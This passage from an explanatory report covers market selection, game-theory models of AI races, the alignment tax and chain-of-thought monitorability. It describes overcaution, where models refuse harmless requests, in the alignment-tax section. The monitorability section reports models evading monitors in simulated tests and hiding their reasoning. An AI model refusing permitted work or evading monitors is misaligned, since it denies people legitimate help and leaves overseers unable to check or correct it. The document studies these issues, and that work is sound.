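Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets don't quickly remove inefficient ones. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared American factories within narrowly defined industries. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson also cites a study of China and India that found average ratios of more than five to one.

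Studies that count physical output find even more variation in productivity than those that measure output by revenue, as most data do. Prices could still explain part of the gap in revenue data, because a factory with few local competitors can charge more. The gap also doesn't necessarily close with time. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the productivity gap between the least productive American shops and those in the middle grew from 1987 to 2017.

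Syverson lists management as one possible explanation, citing research by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen. To the extent that management is the cause, badly run firms can stay in business alongside much better ones.

Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry economists have studied. Production also shifts towards them as they grow, new plants open and weak ones close, which Syverson calls a substantial source of overall productivity growth. Market selection can therefore change an economy a great deal over decades, even if many inefficient firms are in business at any one time.

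A factory that produces about half as much as a leading competitor from the same inputs has a far bigger handicap than a lender whose human review adds 2% to its costs. This suggests that a small review cost will rarely put a firm out of business by itself. The comparison is rough, though, because an unproductive factory may survive by paying low wages or selling to nearby customers, and an online lender may not be able to do either.

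Productivity gaps also tend to fade. Factories typically keep 60% to 80% of their lead or deficit from one year to the next. Suppose lenders that keep human oversight grow more slowly than the rest, and the growth gap starts at 20% and shrinks by a fifth each year. The yearly gaps would add up to 100%, and the ratio of the overseen lenders' market share to that of the rest would level off at about 37% of its starting value rather than fall toward zero.

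The cost of paying a clerk doesn't fade in that way, though, and the disadvantage may even grow as AI makes the rest of the work cheaper and faster. Firms may also copy each other faster than these factories did. In the models that Nelson describes, gaps between firms persist partly because copying takes time, but two lenders can rent the same AI model from the same supplier.

### When the better decision-maker loses

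A market can also favour firms that make worse decisions. Blume and Easley describe Dutta and Radner's finding that firms that maximise expected profit are not the most likely to survive. Such a firm limits how much it keeps in reserve and pays out the rest to its owners, so a run of bad years will eventually bankrupt it. A more cautious firm earns less for its owners but lasts longer. Human reviewers could act like a reserve if they lose the firm money in ordinary years but adapt in a crisis, as car-loan underwriters did in the pandemic.

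The profitability of a practice can also depend on how many firms use it. As some firms grow and others shrink, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profit. Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can therefore drive out efficient ones, and that the industry may never reach a stable state. In lending, if nearly everyone used similar models without human review, the models would wrongly refuse many of the same good applicants. A lender whose clerks could recognise these applicants would have little competition for them. Review would then become more profitable as it became rarer, and some of it would survive, though trained reviewers might be hard to find by then.

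Investors don't reliably correct such mistakes. In theory, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth if all investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible outcome. Real markets don't offer all those trades. Blume and Easley show that optimists can then push an asset's price so high that better-informed investors prefer to spend more now and save less, and the optimists can end up with the wealth instead. Investors who overrate unreviewed AI could therefore keep funding it for a long time.

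### Small costs and rare disasters

Market selection depends on a firm's total profit, and the cost of human review is only one part of that. A lender with a trusted name might charge $5 more per loan, pay for a $4 review and still earn more than an unknown rival. Patents or a lack of competitors can protect a firm in the same way.

These advantages make human review affordable, but they don't give managers a reason to keep it. The trusted lender could drop review and earn another $4 a loan, and its shareholders may ask why it hasn't. Review can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its cost. If the lenders that employ reviewers also run expensive branches, the cost of the branches may allow a competitor with neither to drive them out.

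Disasters may be too rare to drive careless firms out of the market quickly. Suppose lenders without human review grow by 10% a year, but each has a 3% chance every year of a failure that closes it. Lenders with review grow by 8% a year without that risk. Failures cut the first group's overall growth to about 7% a year, so it slowly loses market share to the second. But after ten years, about 74% of the lenders without review are still open, and each is about 20% larger than a lender with review that started at the same size. A manager deciding whether to copy them would see mostly successes.

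The danger is greater if the careless lenders all use the same model and one shock would close them all. There is then a 74% chance of no failures in ten years, and the careful lenders may also have given up review by the time the shock comes.

### Can a company legally run without people?

American company law still requires people at the top. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that Delaware and other states require every company director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Under a model law that many states draw on, shareholders can unanimously abolish the board, but they then control the company themselves.

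A limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible kind of business, may offer a way around this. Someone could set up an LLC, sign an agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's instructions, and then withdraw as its only member. Under a uniform act written for states to adopt, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan argues that the agreement might override this limit, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that members can't change. Still, Fagan concludes that businesses without human managers are probably unlawful.

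A law that requires companies to have human directors may still leave those directors with little control. Fagan gives the example of a tax-preparation company whose AI reads the tax code and updates its own advice. At first, the directors might need human specialists to check the updates. Fagan expects that once the AI is better than the specialists, directors could meet their duties just by making sure it stays better, perhaps by confirming that the software is up to date.

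By this reasoning, Critch's hypothetical board, which tells its AI to stop waiting for meetings, might be acting lawfully. But Fagan cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who argues that directors must keep some discretion to overrule an AI.

Every company must have human directors, so no rival can gain an advantage by abolishing its board. But a few directors cost a large company very little, and most of the savings from removing human oversight would come from cutting the lower-level staff who check individual decisions. Fagan notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, since machines can't anticipate every change in circumstances. Fagan expects companies to begin by splitting off parts of the business that can run on fixed rules. Courts could often still hold the parent company responsible for those parts under existing law.

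Law-abiding firms could also face competition from AI with no identifiable owner. If nobody could trace the owner of a tax-filing program, the government would struggle to tax its income, and the program could undercut competitors that pay tax. Services with known owners might then decline. Fagan proposes giving such a program to whoever first gains access and takes control of it, with a bounty if the program isn't valuable enough to attract anyone. The new owner would owe tax, so the program would lose its unfair advantage, but the owner could still let it run without checking its work.

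## What do formal models of a race to the bottom show?

Market selection can shrink a lender even if it never considers its rivals. Game theory covers the case in which each firm acts on what it expects its rivals to do. Game-theoretic models of AI races show when a firm gains by cutting safety, even though every firm would be better off if none did.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are developing the same AI product, and the first to finish earns a prize of 100. If both have people check the work at each stage, or if neither does, each firm wins half the time. A firm that drops the checks while its rival keeps them works faster and wins 80% of the time. But each firm that drops them adds a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the prize. If p is 20%, the average payoffs are:

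| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 50 each | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A drops oversight** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | 30 each |

Firm A gains 14 by dropping oversight whatever Firm B does, because it gets 64 rather than 50 if B keeps oversight, and 30 rather than 16 if B drops it. Firm B faces the same choice, so both drop oversight and end up with 30 each instead of 50. If one firm then restored oversight alone, the chance of disaster would fall from 40% to 20%, but that firm's payoff would fall from 30 to 16 while its rival's rose to 64. A rule requiring both firms to keep oversight would give them 50 each.

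A firm that drops oversight alone gets 80 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 50 once p exceeds 37.5%. With these numbers, the threshold is the same if the rival has already dropped oversight, so above 37.5% both firms keep it out of self-interest. The chance of disaster is highest just below the threshold. At 37%, a firm still gets slightly more on average by dropping oversight, so both do it, and the chance of disaster is 74%. Firms act on the risk they believe they face, so if p is 45% but both believe it is 10%, both will drop oversight.

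### Capability, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

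A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), with s capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as teams are added, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by cutting safety. Safety rises with µ, because cutting it improves a team's chance of winning less when teams differ widely in capability.

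The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits its safety level, which it sets at Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

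Lower enmity makes disaster less likely in every version of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes lowering it by having all the firms promise to give away part of the prize if they win. Suppose two firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits. Losing is then half as bad for each firm, so enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. Firms gain most from the pledge when the race is most dangerous, and it binds nobody until every firm has signed. A winner might still become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

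### What makes restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make an AI company in a race more likely to develop its systems responsibly. The company trusts its rivals to do the same, gains a lot if they all do, loses little if it is the only one that does, gains little by acting irresponsibly, and loses a lot if every company acts irresponsibly.

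In the two-firm example, trust alone is not enough to preserve oversight, because a firm that is certain its rival will keep oversight still gains 14 by dropping its own. Trust can help only if the payoffs change. For example, if a firm that dropped oversight alone won only 60% of the time, it would get 48 on average, less than the 50 it would get by keeping oversight.

Suppose instead that customers punish a firm for lacking oversight when its rival has it, which costs the firm 20. A firm that drops oversight alone now gets 44. Each firm does best by copying the other, and it does better to keep oversight if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to do the same. Because the choice now depends on trust, inspections that let firms see each other's checks could determine whether both keep oversight.

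Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. They acknowledge that being first may not be worth much. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better.

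### When regulation helps and when it harms

Firms may also copy competitors that are doing well instead of working out the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race. Firms earn a little at each step of development and a large prize at the end. A safe firm pays extra costs and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm moves faster, at speed s, but loses everything with probability p.

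If the final prize is close, earnings along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe firms finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability p. Firms are therefore better off all being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3s).

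If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves the firms worse off, so regulation helps. Above 78%, firms choose to be safe without regulation, so it changes nothing. Below 33%, firms do best by taking the risk, so regulation costs them money. With more than two firms, unsafe behaviour spreads over a wider range of risks, so regulation helps in more cases.

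When the prize for winning the race is distant, firms depend on their earnings at each step, which they lose whenever they are caught being unsafe. They may then be too cautious, avoiding risks so small that they would all earn more by taking them. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise welfare in these cases.

In the model, welfare means the average payoff of the firms in the race. A society that bore part of the damage would want regulation at lower levels of risk than the model implies, so the model's finding that regulation can do harm doesn't apply when the damage falls on the public.

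The model also has every firm compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which a few firms have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions. They suggest that regulators might steer a whole industry by focusing on a few firms.

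### Racing ahead of a moving safety threshold

Real firms can speed up or slow down in response to each other, and safety research may make a given level of AI less dangerous over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, includes both features in its model.

In one model, at every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle without risk, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a careful firm shares the danger its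 rival creates.

Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that any position above the threshold carries the same yearly risk of disaster. The model then has three regions:

| Risk above the threshold | What the firms do in equilibrium |
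|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | They race |
| 10% to 20% a year | They may either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above 20% a year | They keep pace with safety, unless it is too far behind |

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. If the risk is smaller, each firm does better when both race than when both hold back. The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the risk is larger, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

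In the middle region, both firms would rather go slowly together. Each will go slowly if it expects its rival to do the same, but will race against a rival that always races. A firm therefore cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down, and what the firms expect of each other matters as much as the danger. The two-firm example had no such region because each firm chose once and could not respond to the other.

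Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth while waiting for safety to catch up. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 4% and 8%. But when safety is already far behind, a leader may keep racing even if its rival would also slow down, because it would have to stop for a long time and its existing AI would remain dangerous while it waited.

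Hidden progress makes restraint harder. AI companies often have stronger models internally than they have released. If a firm can hide its progress for a period L, it can race for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L × (1 − g), which the rival cannot close while both firms race.

In the middle region, restraint can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. If firms in the same example discount future profits at 25% a year, then under the paper's formula restraint can survive a delay of about eight months when the yearly risk is 11%, and about four years when it is 15%. Restraint fails below the lower boundary however short the delay, and above the upper boundary it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

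This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information adds danger, but the two models differ in what firms can do with information. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses a safety level once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to punish cheating, because they can react to what a rival does.

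### One lab's restraint against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow a race between three AI labs. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on making their models more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff would cut that share of computing power to 0.06%. The labs would then take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

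The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that labs spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of competition so that labs in the model choose that share. The model can therefore show what a common rule would change if the scenario were right, but not how fast labs race or how dangerous racing is. The effect of the rule also depends on an assumed rate of progress in safety research.

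Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Gan removes these forces one at a time to see how much of the gap in catastrophe risk comes from the contest for the prize. The result depends on the order, because the two forces multiply each other. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap with the common rule. If labs instead start by counting all the risk they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

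| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Competition is thus the larger cause in the more dangerous scenario but not in the milder one. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, even the strongest competition doesn't make the model's labs choose the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%, although these estimates weren't specifically for a full-speed race.

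One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule, because either rival can still cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. Even a mild common rule that delayed every lab by at most 12 months would reduce the risk more, to 47%.

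A rule about safety alone also reduces risk less than one about speed. If every lab had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to leave the pace unchanged.

### How people and language models play the race

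In several of these models, a large enough danger makes competitors careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with about 340 people playing in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each further round it had a 20% chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won a large prize but could lose everything. The chance of losing rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

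The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then built a model to interpret these results. At its standard settings, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, so they had to add a lot of random behaviour to match what people did. The players risked only their winnings in a game, but the result is still a reason to doubt that firms will change course sharply once the risk crosses a threshold.

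Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, which fits the idea that one firm's safety cuts lead to another's. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. Being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both played Safe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other).

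*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game in August 2026 with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People also used a much wider variety of patterns of play than most of the models, which repeated a few.

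In races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if its prompt described a cautious executive and 63% of the time if it described a risk-taking one. If firms let AI agents make competitive decisions, the agents' caution may depend heavily on what the firms tell them.

It isn't clear that the models could reason correctly about the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices may have depended more on the words "safe" and "unsafe" than on the incentives. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

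### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity that a firm can increase only by slowing down. Applying them to human oversight requires assuming that removing people makes a firm both faster and more dangerous, which isn't always true. A firm whose tired reviewers approve nearly everything would gain speed and lose little safety by removing them. But if a reviewer would have caught a fault like the one that ruined Knight Capital's trading, a firm that removes that reviewer may save a few minutes and lose the race. A firm could also increase safety while reducing human oversight, by no longer reviewing single decisions and spending the money on better testing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification in their own work, which treats responsible development as all or nothing.

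Many of the models also assume that the race ends and that the prize goes mainly to the winner. These assumptions don't fit a lender, which can come second and still have customers, and can correct a bad policy after the first losses. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development, too, could be a permanent contest to stay ahead, in which firms meet repeatedly and have more chances to reward restraint.

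The most important thing these models leave out, for human oversight, is harm to outsiders. Firms in the models hold back because a disaster would destroy their own profits. But biased software for assessing defendants, an example from Askell and colleagues, mainly harms the defendants, not the company that sells it or the court that buys it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain restraint more easily if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

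In the two-firm example, suppose a disaster destroys only half the prize and the rest of the damage falls on the public. Each firm then gains by dropping oversight even if p is 50%, which makes disaster certain when both drop it. A firm that drops oversight gets 60 rather than 50 if its rival keeps it, and 25 rather than 15 if its rival doesn't. Both firms would still welcome a common rule requiring oversight, since each would get 50 under it rather than 25. If the firms lost nothing in a disaster, they would get 50 each with or without the rule, and only the people at risk would have a reason to demand it.

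## How large is the alignment tax, and who can afford it?

The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes with making an AI system aligned and keeping it open to oversight. Being careful puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race only to the extent of this tax.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and its popularity to Christiano. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* proposed that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, than one that cut every corner. Christiano put the tax on the main slide of a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, he thought people could deal with it either by finding ways to pay it, such as getting rivals to pay it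 together, or by reducing it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax of a very simple method. They gave language models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models became worse at tasks such as coding, presumably because the prompt interfered with their performance. Larger models did about as well with the prompt as without it.

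### Five costs under one name

| Part of the tax | What to measure | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Drop in test scores after alignment training | Arises in training, but affects every use |
| Slower answers | Extra waiting time | Every use |
| Extra computing | Added computing per answer | Every use |
| Development | Staff, data and months before release | Once per model |
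| Refused uses | Harmless requests that the model turns down | Every refusal |

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers can measure lost capability by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model can match an unaligned one only by answering each question twice and keeping the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra attempts, as in the first example, gives 30%.

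Researchers who publish a figure for "the tax" often measure only one of these parts. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only a fall in reasoning ability. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts usefulness lost on harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse to tell a lender how fraudsters forge payslips, a loss that a mathematics test would not detect. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effort of reaching a safety target from the capability lost on the way, because a developer could spend heavily on safety training without making the model less capable.

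### Paying once or paying on every answer

Suppose a developer spends $50 million aligning a model. That comes to half a cent per answer if the model gives 10 billion answers, and a twentieth of a cent if it gives 100 billion. The cost of human review per case doesn't fall with volume like this. If a lender pays $4 to have a person review each loan, the millionth review still costs $4.

Recurring safety costs put a developer at a greater competitive disadvantage than one-time costs. A rival that skips the $50 million saves a fixed sum, but once both models are on sale, the careful developer can serve each additional customer at the same cost as the rival. If the rival instead skips a cost incurred on every answer, it can undercut the careful developer on every sale, and its total saving grows with the market. Lost capability has a similar effect to a recurring cost, even though it arises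 in training, because customers get a slightly worse model each time they use it.

Developers can sometimes do the extra computing that alignment requires once, instead of in every conversation. Askell, Bai and colleagues had a model read a 4,600-word prompt before each conversation, which took extra computing every time. They also trained a model to behave as if it had already read the prompt, which moved that computing into training.

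Delay falls in between, because it recurs with each new model. According to Leike, alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because staff could reuse code and data. He warned that this time saving might not last, since developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

### What researchers have measured

The classic early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) called the cost of alignment modest relative to that of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. InstructGPT's scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI recovered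 most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the human-feedback training.

More recent results vary widely between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adjusted the strength of alignment in two small open models. Raising it from zero to a high setting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 57.0% to 54.7%. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, which means it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which fits Llama much better than Qwen. On a test of truthfulness, Llama's score rose by about seven points and Qwen's by about five.

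The size of the tax also depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data to encourage good behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also says that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with a low tax. If so, the taxes that firms actually incur will look small partly because firms have avoided methods with a high tax.

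A developer can also give up some capability on purpose. Suppose it removes cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model scores 81% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the developer's previous model scored 36%, it has given up a sixth of the improvement it would have made.

A tax this narrow needn't reduce the developer's sales much, because most customers don't buy a model to attack computers. Security firms that use the same skills to test their own defences might find the model less useful. The safety gain would also be uncertain, because a model that scores 81% might still do a lot of harm.

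### The price of readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every test than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

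OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to get more revealing reasoning. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a large model that reasons little, and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. Spending that computing on the large model instead would give slightly more capability and much less monitorability. OpenAI didn't count the extra waiting time, and it trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Because this tax applies to every answer, it is the kind that puts a developer at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

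The alignment tax will probably rise, because better models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in a model's design increased how much models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

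*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that every improvement in how well a model predicts text also helps it work without writing its reasoning down. Developers compete hard on that kind of improvement, so they can't keep a model's reasoning readable just by leaving it alone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, sees the same trend. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded a monitor more often when it saw only their actions, so watching actions is a poor substitute for reading their reasoning. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*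 (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that the reasoning of its model Astra is less monitorable than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki had also co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which researchers from several competing companies urged developers to consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning. OpenAI understood the danger and still released a less readable model, as one would expect if each developer wanted everyone to hold back but wouldn't do so alone. This doesn't prove that rivalry was the reason.

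Developers may be able to restore some of the readability of a model's reasoning during training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. Monitoring improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also in models without that problem. If the method works on the most capable models, developers could bear part of the alignment tax once, during training, instead of on every answer.

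### When customers pay for alignment

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the best case as no tax, meaning that an aligned model performs as well as an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* questions whether zero is the lower limit, since aligning a system might also make it more useful.

Leike reports that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run. GPT-3 was difficult to use because it had learned to continue text rather than to help users. A lender would likewise pay more for a model that follows its lending policy and flags uncertainty than for a slightly more capable one that invents an employer's reference.

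But buyers can reward only the alignment they can see. Askell, Bai and colleagues define an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless. A lender can judge within days whether a model is helpful. The lender will also catch some dishonesty, but a well-made false reference may go unnoticed for years. Creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly refuses are harmed, but they have no say in which model the lender buys. Leike also notes that the preference for InstructGPT does not account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which may add to the tax when they make a model refuse legitimate requests.

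Competition can remove the parts of alignment that customers can't see, even when the overall tax is negative, meaning that alignment brings in more money than it costs. Suppose two developers each charge $1.00 for a task. Each spends 5 cents on making its model follow instructions and 5 cents on finding hidden faults. Customers would pay only 80 cents for a model with neither, so alignment is profitable as a whole. If one developer stops looking for hidden faults and charges 95 cents, customers see two models that follow instructions equally well and choose the cheaper one. The other developer then has a reason to make the same cut, even though alignment is still profitable overall.

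The argument is weaker if outsiders can test models for hidden faults and publish the results, because customers could then compare models on those faults too. Customers can also learn from a public failure what they should have been paying for, but only after the damage has happened.

### Who can pay

A developer with a clear lead can give up some performance and still have the best model. If its model scores 90 on a test that customers care about and the next best scores 85, it can lose four points without falling behind. A lead in time works the same way, though a three-month safety delay uses up all of a three-month lead.

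Firms with market power can pay the tax out of profit, though they may prefer to keep the money. A developer that keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales can absorb a tax of 10 cents, while one that keeps 5 cents would make a loss. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in the long run for companies that rent out language models, because business customers can switch easily. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which spread more widely, though Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways.

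Companies can afford a much larger tax if their rivals must pay it too, because customers can't avoid it by switching. They would lose only the customers who decide to use less AI. Leike concludes that without enforced standards for everyone, companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant tax. Even a shared requirement would burden smaller developers more. A $50 million requirement costs half a cent per answer for a developer that sells 10 billion answers and 5 cents for one that sells a billion, so large firms may welcome a rule that would drive smaller rivals out of business.

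Competition on price matters much less when a developer uses AI for its own safety research, because it isn't selling that research to customers. Suppose the research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model if the AI doing it were unaligned. Leike calculates that an alignment tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11% of that budget. Delay would still be a problem, because the developer would have to slow its other work whenever safety research fell behind.

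## Are AI developers removing people from their own research?

When an AI company uses AI for its own research, customers can't see whether a person checked the work. But the company is still racing its rivals to build the best model, and every human check takes time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) argues that competition and better technology will lead developers to hand more and more of their research to AI agents, until no person remains in the loop. Most of its authors work at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models and could gain work from the outside checks the paper recommends.

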